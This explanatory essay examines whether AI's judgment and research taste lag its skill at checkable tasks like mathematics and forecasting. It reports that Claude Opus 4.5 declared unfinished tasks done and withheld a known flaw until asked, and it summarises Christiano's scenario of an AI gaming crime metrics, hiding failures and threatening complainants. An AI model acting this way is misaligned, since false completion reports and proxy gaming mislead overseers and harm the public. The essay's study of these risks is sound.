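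Claude did much better at open-ended research when people gave it a score to aim for. In one experiment, it had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

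The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score and did far worse. The two experiments used different problems and budgets, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that AI can look like a creative researcher as long as someone else has decided what counts as progress. Anthropic still lists choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends as human advantages. It also suggests that research taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

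METR, an outside organization, has checked part of this account. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

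According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If both findings are right, the research feedback loop has started while people still supply much of the judgment. But METR's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, so nobody knows whether progress in research taste has sped up as much. Outsiders also can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the bulk of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

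The most favourable recent result for research taste is GPT-6.2 Astra's score on TasteVal, which was above the previous trend. An OpenAI employee called the score shocking and doubted that taste would limit AI's ability to improve itself. However, Mowshowitz doubts whether the benchmark measures taste at all, and he warned in thezvi that some of the test material might have leaked to the model.

### Choosing problems in mathematics

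The Fields medallist Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026. He found the results extraordinarily impressive, and hadn't necessarily expected to see one of the problems solved in his lifetime. But he didn't think AI was better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics. If it were, he argued, it would have produced many more results, because it works so much faster than people.

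Gowers noticed that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were solved with counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general claim, as 9 refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. Finding one can be extremely hard, but it may not require a new theory that explains why many things are true. Gowers was cautious about the pattern, partly because it is surprisingly hard to define what counts as a counterexample. For instance, a theorem about all sufficiently large numbers can be restated as a claim that one number with a special property exists.

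He expected his remarks to date quickly, and some did. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September fits the pattern, because it shows that a particular kind of flow can break down, but Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't, because it establishes a claim about infinitely many numbers. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October looks much like the flood that Gowers had found missing, although nobody has counted how many of them are correct.

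These results still don't test whether AI can choose good problems. People posed all the famous conjectures that AI has solved, some more than a century ago, and a problem's fame is a strong hint that it deserves attention. To show that it can choose well, an AI would have to propose its own conjectures, and mathematicians would have to find them worth working on. Their value could take years to become clear, because an unimportant conjecture can look much like a profound one at first.

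### Forecasting world events

AI has improved faster than expected at predicting elections, wars and other events, which many people would regard as a matter of judgment. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and are scored on accuracy. During the tournament its users put the chance of an AI victory at 15%, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

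Luck plays a large part in a single tournament. A season has only about fifty questions, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, using its own changing set of questions.

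In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the combined forecast of its users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The first date was slightly too early for general-purpose models, which were still approaching the users' forecast in May. The second may be too late for specialised systems. During the summer, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best of these would score about 31 on a scale where the professionals scored 36. At the usual improvement of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in about six months. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI already equalled or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions.

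This is weaker evidence against gap forecasts than it seems, because a computer can mark a prediction once the event has happened, and the past provides a huge number of questions with known answers. Suppose a developer hides everything published after January 2025 from an AI and asks it how likely some event was to occur by March. If the event did occur, a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and a forecast of 60% has one of 0.16. The developer can repeat this with thousands of old questions in a day. Human forecasters cannot practise this way because they cannot forget the news. Forecasting startups already rerun their systems on old questions to see which instructions and sources would have worked better.

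Predictions are also easier to compare than business strategies, because one election result is enough to mark any number of forecasts of that election.

This defence could make the forecast impossible to disprove, because whenever AI becomes good at a task, a gap forecaster can decide afterwards that the task was checkable all along. Naming the hard tasks in advance is fairer. Conditional forecasts are a good candidate, because strategy depends on questions like "If we enter this market, what will happen to our profits?" About a year before the November assessment, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected it to improve gradually.

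The institute is also testing AI with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what each choice leads to. If AI learned to judge the effects of decisions in the game and this skill carried over to real policy, developers could practise strategy without waiting years for results. There is no evidence so far that the skill would carry over.

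A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the startups, explains AI's success differently in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He argues that AI's judgment is generally still worse than people's, but that forecasting needs less judgment than he used to think. People often rely on intuition because a proper analysis would take too long, but AI can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

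If he is right, a tournament victory shows that AI can sometimes forecast well without human judgment, not that it has acquired it. The difference hardly matters to someone who only needs a good forecast, but it matters more when there are few comparable past cases to analyse. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters, who had underestimated AI progress for years, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Nobody has yet been able to test AI's forecasts over many years.

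Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who later helped lead the study of AI-written research papers, expected that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance plays such a large part and people are already close to the best possible accuracy. Parity between AI and trained people is consistent with their view. Astral Codex Ten suggested that two more years of results should settle the question.

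If their argument is right and nobody can forecast elections much better than the best people do, AI will never be vastly superhuman at it, however good its judgment becomes. An AI that was far better than people at mathematics but only equal to them at forecasting might therefore have no weakness in judgment.

### Practical sense and GPT-6.2 Astra

An AI system's practical sense includes working out what its user wants and knowing when the job is finished. The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 suggests that these abilities can get worse while technical skill improves. Mowshowitz had thought that models had largely stopped misunderstanding what users wanted, but concluded from user reports that the problem had returned.

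Every, a company that tests new models on its own daily work, gave Astra one of the harshest reviews. Nobody on its team of about 30 who tried the model switched to it for regular use. The team found it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software, and its designs were good by default but hard to vary. People with very hard, well-defined problems were happier. One user reported that Astra had finished a mathematics project he had worked on with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months.

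Several users had a Claude model deal with them and supervise Astra on narrow tasks. One advised having the main AI watch Astra to keep it from getting lost in details. If this arrangement works as well as they claim, a model with poor practical sense can still be very useful as long as another model or a person provides that sense.

These reports are a selection of comments, mostly from enthusiasts, and they conflict. Astra was a step back for writing, according to Every, while another user thought it wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models but had worse judgment. It did well on at least one test of practical sense. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave it 37.6% on a measure of alignment, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz doubted that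 such tests measure what they are supposed to. His own verdict is one experienced commentator's reading of the evidence. He suspects that part of the trouble is misalignment rather than a lack of ability.

Many of the users who disliked Astra preferred Claude Fable 5.2, which had about the same score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Poor practical sense therefore doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of strong technical skill, and may depend a good deal on how a company trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the new models needed more work to be pleasant to use and promised to prioritize this in the next releases. If OpenAI fixes the problem within a few months, that would suggest this kind of judgment can catch up much faster than the gap forecasts predict for research taste.

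## Is the gap real, or a product of how it is measured?

A model can look worse at judgment than at mathematics simply because people score the two differently. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as a success however many attempts failed before it, while a wedding planner who forgets to book the caterer has failed even if everything else went well. The apparent gap could also depend on which tasks forecasters track, on models performing below their ability, and on overestimates of human judgment.

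### Best successes and worst failures

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows how much the scoring rule matters. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each computer task in a set ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. If people scored mathematics by the first rule and judgment by the second, they could see a gap of about 42 points between two equally capable systems.

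Changing the required success rate can even reverse a ranking. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt forecast a time horizon for easily checked software of years to decades at a 50% success rate, but hours or days at 90%. If those horizons were five years and one day, they could be compared with an imaginary AI event planner's horizons of one week at 50% and two days at 90%. The software AI's horizon would be about 250 times as long as the planner's at 50%, but half as long at 90%.

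The drop can be this steep because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the AI. Greenblatt notes that a 50% success rate mostly reflects these differences rather than random failures on any given task. Suppose one in eight software tasks longer than a day includes something the AI can't do at all, and it finishes every other task, however long. It then succeeds on 87.5% of tasks longer than a day, so its 90% horizon is one day and its 50% horizon has no limit.

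*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average success rates hide this pattern. It scores the consistency of an AI's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averages the scores over tasks. An AI that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an AI that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both succeed 50% of the time on average, but the first is much easier to work with because people can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

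Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. They measured reliability by a model's consistency, how well it coped with small changes such as reworded instructions, and how well it identified answers that were likely to be wrong. This suggests another reason judgment might seem to improve slowly. If people judge an AI wedding planner by its reliability and an AI mathematician by its best proof, the planner will seem to lag even if both are gaining skill at the same pace.

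The reliability score also has problems. Part of it rewards an AI for taking the same steps each time, which the researchers accept may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. A scientist who tries a different approach on each attempt may be showing good judgment.

The different scoring rules for mathematics and judgment are also partly justified, because they reflect a real difference between the tasks. Mathematicians can discard failed proofs and keep the one that passes, so only the best result counts, but a couple planning a wedding gets one attempt.

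A gap also remains when both kinds of task are held to the same standard. Greenblatt estimates that horizons are 20 times longer on easily checked software than on METR's tasks, using a 50% success rate for both.

### Milestones that are easy to specify

Cotra conceded on Planned Obsolescence that her milestones favour AI partly because they are easy to specify. Other forecasters are also under pressure to choose such milestones, since nobody can score a vague one, but tasks that are easy to describe to a forecaster are just as easy to give to an AI.

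Specifying a task can also remove some of the judgment it would normally require. Cotra's wedding example lists jobs such as finding a venue within the budget, keeping a seating chart and scheduling the toasts. A real couple may not know whether they want a big wedding, and a good planner helps them decide. Stating a theorem precisely, by contrast, doesn't make it easier to prove. Easily specified milestones may therefore make AI's judgment look better than it is, and the gap look smaller.

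Setting goals is a part of strategic judgment that such milestones leave out. *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement* describes a study in the journal *Decision Analysis* that compared ChatGPT with experts at defining objectives for organisations and public policy. The AI could suggest viable objectives, but their overall quality fell short unless people intervened. The study assessed only the objectives, so it can't show whether an organisation would have done better with the experts' objectives.

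AI judgment that hasn't been measured could also be better than its reputation. A coding AI makes hundreds of small decisions in a long project, and people rarely write about the sensible ones. Those who report the bad ones are often using the model for demanding work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt warned that he often had AI work alone for long periods on very difficult, hard-to-check tasks. He expected fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

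Such users also move on to harder tasks as models improve. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake on 30% of projects near the limit of its ability, wherever that limit is. Someone who always works near the limit will see no improvement from year to year, while someone who repeats last year's projects will see fewer mistakes. Greenblatt thinks AI companies' tests for bad behaviour may show progress partly because the tasks stay the same. By the same reasoning, complaints from demanding users may hide progress.

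Researchers could reduce the bias by drawing tasks at random from real work. Greenblatt has the impression that horizons are shorter on random tasks from AI companies than on METR's suite, which suggests that chosen tasks do favour AI. But somebody still has to mark the results, and if researchers drop the tasks that nobody can mark, they lose much of the strategic judgment they wanted to measure.

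### Can't, or doesn't?

A model may make some bad decisions because of what it has learned to aim for, even when it could have made better ones. If training rewarded work that looked finished, the model may stop early or oversell a result that it could have recognised as weak.

Greenblatt found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then reported that it had finished. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically acknowledged at once that it hadn't. In another case, an AI wrote a set of multi-step questions that accidentally included the answer to one of the steps. It showed him a sample without mentioning the problem, but identified it immediately when he asked about any issues.

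Greenblatt blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. A grader may give a higher mark to a confident report than to an honest one that lists what is missing. He describes the models' behavior as a collection of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think they were pursuing their own coherent goal or sabotaging his work. In many of his examples, he isn't sure how much was misalignment and how much was lack of ability.

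The cause of the gap affects forecasts of how long it will last. If a model can't recognise a weak result, its developers need a more capable model, and the length of the gap depends on how quickly they can build one. If it can recognise a weak result but has learned not to mention it, they need to change what training rewards, which might improve the existing model within months. More capability alone wouldn't solve this second problem and could make it harder to notice. Greenblatt's impression was that AI's ability to make its work look good was improving faster than its ability to do good work, especially where the work was hard to check.

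Asking a model about its work is the simplest way to find out what it could have noticed, but the question can be a hint. Greenblatt once asked an AI to look for issues where there were none, and it repeatedly asked him where the problem was. A fair test would therefore include sound work. A model that reports a serious flaw in 90% of flawed datasets and 5% of sound ones can tell them apart, but if the second figure is 80%, the model is mostly reacting to the question. Even a model that passes this test may lack the judgment to ask the question unprompted.

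Another test is to keep the same model and change its working procedure. Greenblatt made Opus 4.5 go through a checklist and have a second AI review its work before stopping. Together with other safeguards, this mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, so the model was capable of more than it did by default. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made performance worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without a checklist, it often skipped parts of the task. He knew of no instructions that reliably avoided both problems, which suggests that the model also could not judge how much checking was enough.

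Brief retraining would provide further evidence. If a few examples with better rewards fixed the problem on unfamiliar tasks, the model probably had most of the skill already. If it needed as much practice as a model learning the skill for the first time, it more likely lacked the skill.

Some failures may simply come from the limits of a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can work with at once. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its window filled up. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and tended to get much further before stopping early. Greenblatt thought the larger window explained most of the improvement in practice.

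The gap remains even if misaligned motives explain many of the failures. To reward honest, careful work, developers have to distinguish it from work that only looks careful, which is hardest on tasks they can't easily check. For tasks about as hard to check as his own, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work. If he is right, better training could fix much everyday bad judgment by the spring of 2027 and still leave AI unreliable at strategy.

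### How good is human judgment?

People who say that AI lacks strategic judgment are often comparing it with a very good human strategist. Few organisations track how their leaders' decisions turn out, so AI could become better at strategy than most leaders well before anyone could prove it.

Suppose 55% of a board's major decisions turn out well, and 60% of an AI's would. Researchers would need about 1,500 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A board that makes ten major decisions a year would take 150 years to make that many. This assumes that everyone agrees on which decisions turned out well, and that luck in one doesn't affect the next.

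Researchers can get results sooner by studying similar decisions whose outcomes are known quickly. The draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compares AI models' and people's predictions of which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and fundraising was still under way, so nobody knew the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The human forecasters were 346 managers, whose answers the researchers combined into one ranking, and three investors with MBA training.

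The researchers scored the rankings in two ways. The first was rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the result. The second was the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects, divided by the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Money raised by its top five, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | Over 83% |
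| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 85% |
| Random choice | 0 | 19% |

Gemini put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The worst human result was a correlation of 0.04, and the investors' rankings agreed only modestly with one another. The leading models clearly did better than the people on this measure.

On the other measure, the managers did about as well as the leading models. They ranked the projects poorly overall, but their top five included most of the big successes. One project raised about $482,000, more than a third of the total for all 30, so finding it mattered far more than ordering the small ones correctly. An investor looking for a few large successes would have had little reason to prefer the best model to the managers' combined ranking.

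NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, a summary from one researcher's business school, suggests that AI may already surpass human judgment in core strategic tasks. The paper itself is more cautious. The projects came with standardised descriptions and produced results quickly. Nobody knows who the world's best strategist is, so a model can't be tested against that person as Deep Blue was against Garry Kasparov at chess. The forecasters also only compared projects that other people had thought of and would carry out. A second round with 26 projects gave broadly similar results for the models, but it included no human forecasters.

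The study also offers some evidence that technical skill and foresight are different abilities. Across 19 models, scores on a coding benchmark explained only about 9% of the variation in foresight, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models for foresight, although they were among the leaders on most common benchmarks. These results could easily change because the study covered so few models and projects. But a lack of outcomes to score can't easily explain them, since every prediction had one.

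Beating a low human standard also doesn't make AI's judgment reliable. Gemini got about one pair in five wrong. People's mistakes may partly cancel out when they disagree. Different versions of GPT-5, however, mostly gave similar rankings, so companies that relied on them might all make the same mistakes. AI's judgment could stay unreliable, as gap forecasts predict, even after it becomes better than most managers' judgment.

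### A superintelligence that can't drive

El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived, two days after Alpöge announced his proof. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because there was still no "level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive itself in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data.

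Other users objected, according to NDTV. One pointed out that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. Another said the official level was irrelevant because superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers.

The best evidence for that reply comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron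 82% menos accidentes* (2026), show 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles up to June 2026.

These comparisons also depend on the human baseline. Jacobs explains in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's cars also drove mostly on slower streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Crashing less often than the average driver on those streets doesn't prove that the cars are safer than an alert, sober driver everywhere.

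LeCun is right that Level 5 hasn't arrived. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no human driver but work only in certain places and conditions. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. LeCun judges the cars by whether they can cope with every condition, while his critics judge them by how often they crash in the conditions where they operate.

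The exchange is a reasonable objection to Musk's claim if superintelligence means being better than people at everything. It is weak evidence about whether Claude has research taste, because Claude and Waymo's driving software are different systems with different training. Driving is also a poor example of a hard-to-verify task, since a crash is usually obvious.

LeCun's point about 20 hours of practice is more relevant to the gap. If AI needs far more examples than people do, it will have the most trouble with skills that have few examples, such as choosing a company's strategy. The reply about 17 years of earlier experience weakens the comparison, but a model also has extensive general training before it practises a specific skill.

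Driving also shows how long it can take to make a system reliable even when its failures are easy to see. The Google project that became Waymo began in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, and was still having trouble with freeway construction in 2026. Developers can't safely let a car learn by crashing thousands of times on real roads.

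## What would happen while the gap lasted?

If Hilton is right, AI would transform a few sciences during the gap and change the rest of the economy much less. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he expects AI to completely upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. Experimental science would speed up noticeably, but less, because a shortage of theorems rarely holds it back. A biologist, for example, would still have to wait for cells to grow. Hilton warns that this is probably a poor overall prediction, since he deliberately considers only one technological change.

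### Growth and office work

There could be a lot of upheaval even if the world economy grew by less than 10% a year. Three years of growth at 9% a year would make it about 30% larger, compared with 9% larger at the recent rate of about 3%. Hilton thinks AI could still dominate politics and dramatically affect jobs.

One commenter thought Hilton was underestimating the effects of cheap mathematics. Some industries may build and test prototypes only because working out the answer would mean hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. If AI could do the mathematics, a company might get through dozens of designs a day for $1,000, when each one used to take six months and $50,000. The commenter couldn't name such an industry. Another reader compared this to protein structures, which AI can now largely predict. That example partly supports Hilton, because biologists still have to make the proteins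 and test them.

In L Rudolf L's scenario, AI does far more office work than Hilton expects, yet the American economy grows by only about 5% a year in 2031–32. Companies are reluctant to fire people, partly because they can't tell which employees matter. Some that do fire people discover too late that one person held essential knowledge or kept the organisation on course. Most stop hiring, while their existing staff spend a few hours a day checking on AIs and approving the AIs' decisions.

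Investors in the story partly replace business judgment with many attempts. One person can have AI launch a hundred small companies, each with a slightly different idea. Most fail, but a few find a niche, such as software that helps a dozen Brazilian schools get competing bids for their lunches. This works because a failed software company costs very little, whereas a government can't try a hundred pension systems and keep the best.

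### Software with a proof

Hilton lists formal verification among the benefits of mathematical AI because it helps defenders more than most technologies do. Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas testing only shows that it works on the inputs somebody tried. In L Rudolf L's scenario, by about 2030 the most important software is either proven correct or tested so thoroughly that defenders have the advantage over hackers. Much other software remains unproven because a proof adds to the price of code that is otherwise almost free.

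These proofs depend on somebody writing the right specification. Suppose a hospital asks for proof that a drug pump will never exceed the dose a nurse has entered. A pump that delivers nothing meets that specification. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the pump to deliver the dose, which takes practical sense about hospitals rather than skill at proofs. During the gap, mistakes in specifications could cause a larger share of software failures as AI eliminated mistakes in the code.

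### Safety research would speed up unevenly

Hilton also expects faster progress in the mathematical theory of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He says AI already helps him with this work but thinks philosophical hurdles may remain. For example, an AI might prove that a system always meets a formal definition of honesty while people still disagree about whether the definition captures what they mean by the word.

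The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why such hurdles might last. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, the goal is to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. In what he calls normal science, people can use experiments or mathematics to tell good ideas from bad ones. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Conceptual work on alignment includes deciding which dangers to prepare for and whether the evidence makes a convincing case that a system is safe.

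AI has already done well at the first kind of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of models, using benchmarks to measure success. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 AI safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in the field. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one idea, while the agents could keep improving their methods against the benchmarks, so the agents' advantage may have come partly from repeated attempts.

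Carlsmith hopes automated experiments would also make conceptual work easier to automate. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce those results. Methods that passed such tests might help people judge safety arguments whose conclusions nobody can check. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good as the best alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances.

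The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried. Its paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything. Training would remove the mistakes that human reviewers notice and leave the ones they tend to miss. Systems with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five studies has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases, but if they make the same mistakes, that could rise to one in ten.

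A gap could also speed up research on making AI more capable more than research on making it safe. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Mistakes in that research are also often easier to recover from. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe. Another commenter objected that normal science also relies heavily on conceptual progress. If so, AI with poor judgment would automate less of both kinds of research than Carlsmith expects.

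### Trusting AI with the wrong decisions

People who see an AI prove famous theorems may also trust its business advice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people use a model's answers to some questions to guess how it will do on others. The paper shows that a model can be better than its predecessor on every question and still do worse in practice, because people give it questions it is bad at answering.

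Suppose people get 60% of strategy questions right. An older model gets 90% of mathematics questions right but only 40% of strategy questions, so people use it for mathematics and answer the strategy questions themselves. A newer model scores 99% on mathematics and 45% on strategy, and people are so impressed that they let it answer both. The share of correct strategy answers falls from 60% to 45%. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the overall share falls from 75% to 72%.

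Distrust can spread from one use of AI to another, just as trust can. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. People who had seen an AI show poor judgment might therefore trust it too little in mathematics, even if its proofs were sound. Excessive trust would probably last longest in strategy, where mistakes can take years to show.

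Organisations might hand over decisions even if nobody trusted the AI's judgment, because checking its work costs money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a theory in which the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it. MIT Sloan notes in its article on the theory that AI already writes more code than people can review line by line, and companies often release the code anyway.

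Skipping a review can make sense for a company and still be bad for everyone else. Suppose a review costs $1 million and would prevent a failure with a 5% chance of happening. The failure would do $30 million of damage, of which the company would pay $10 million. By skipping the review, the company saves $1 million and adds only $500,000 to its expected losses. But the total expected damage, including the company's share, is $1.5 million, which is more than the review costs.

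*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also predicts that apprenticeships will collapse as AI takes over junior work. During a long gap, companies would then run short of the experienced people they still needed to supply the judgment that AI lacked. The companies in L Rudolf L's scenario that stop hiring would face this shortage within a decade or so.

In the same scenario, the European Union requires companies to keep people involved in many decisions. The companies comply on paper, but admit privately that these people no longer have any real influence. They also compete with firms that let AI do everything. A legal requirement for human approval may therefore do little unless the people giving it have the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

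### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential source of the worry that society will pursue whatever AI can optimise. In the first part, he compares persuading a man called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice with helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To persuade Bob, an AI can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping him decide is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue these two kinds of goal.

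Something easy to measure may still be a poor check of what people want. A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, which is exactly what a mathematician wants to know. But the number of complaints against a police force is only a proxy, or convenient substitute, for public safety. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives other familiar examples, such as counting steps to measure health. AI could therefore be very good at mathematics without causing this problem. The danger comes when organisations use similar skill to optimise proxies.

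Christiano uses law enforcement as one of his examples. It might go wrong like this:

1. A city wants safer streets, so it tells an AI to reduce complaints and make residents report feeling safer.
2. The AI sends patrols to places where they prevent crime, and both measures improve.
3. When better patrols stop producing easy gains, the AI makes the complaint form longer and publishes reassuring news. Complaints keep falling although crime does not.
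4. Officials see the figures and give the AI more control.
5. The AI hides police failures, then manipulates or threatens people who might complain.

The AI needs no aim beyond the two measures for any of this to happen.

Donald Hobson replied in the comments that people would quickly notice and forbid a trick like the longer form. An AI that learned by trial and error would have to be caught many times before it found a method nobody noticed. He expected such systems to be about as well aligned with human interests as modern capitalism.

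This kind of correction has precedents. In the 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer choose his diet, and its answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the computer recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up on the computer's diets. Dantzig could read each answer before he ate anything, but he would have had less chance to step in if the computer had also been ordering and cooking his food.

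Christiano agrees that people will fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning some kinds of manipulation. He expects this to fail once the systems become too complex for people to correct without AI, because the AI helping them will also be pursuing something easy to measure.

Hobson's reply assumes that people remain the best at reasoning about new situations and can still turn the systems off. If a gap forecast is right, the first assumption is reasonable until the gap closes. The second could fail much earlier. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from reversing the change.

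Carl Shulman, another commenter on Christiano's essay, doubted that society would stay partly out of control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve alignment further and reverse most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly all control. His argument for the first outcome is weaker during a gap, because deciding what counts as manipulation takes judgment, and an AI could find every message that changed people's votes but be unable to tell which ones had misled them.

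### Would a short gap be safer?

A short gap would give AI with poor judgment less time to do damage, but it would also give people less time to prepare. If the city in the example reviewed its crime measures once a year, it would have four chances to correct them during a four-year gap and perhaps none during a six-month gap.

The length of the gap matters for safety research too. Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, eight for experiments and two for conceptual work. If AI made the experiments ten times faster, the programme would take 2.8 years, which would fit into a four-year gap but not a one-year gap. Even instant experiments wouldn't make it fit into one year, because the conceptual work would still take two.

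If the gap were short, AI with good judgment could then help finish the conceptual work, provided people could tell whether its help was sound. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of taking control from people could also do alignment research as well as the top experts. But getting that research from it safely would be difficult, and people would have had little time to test methods for evaluating it. He also warns that companies may automate AI research first and other sciences much later. In that case, techniques for evaluating research in fields such as biology might arrive too late to help with alignment.

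Christiano thought that fast progress would worsen the problems he described, but they scared him even if people had several years. A long gap gives organisations time to become dependent on AI and lose experienced staff. In L Rudolf L's scenario, people learn to control what AIs aim for, and the AIs do as they are told. But by 2040 people have lost control of events, because they have delegated so much that they no longer understand the economy they own.

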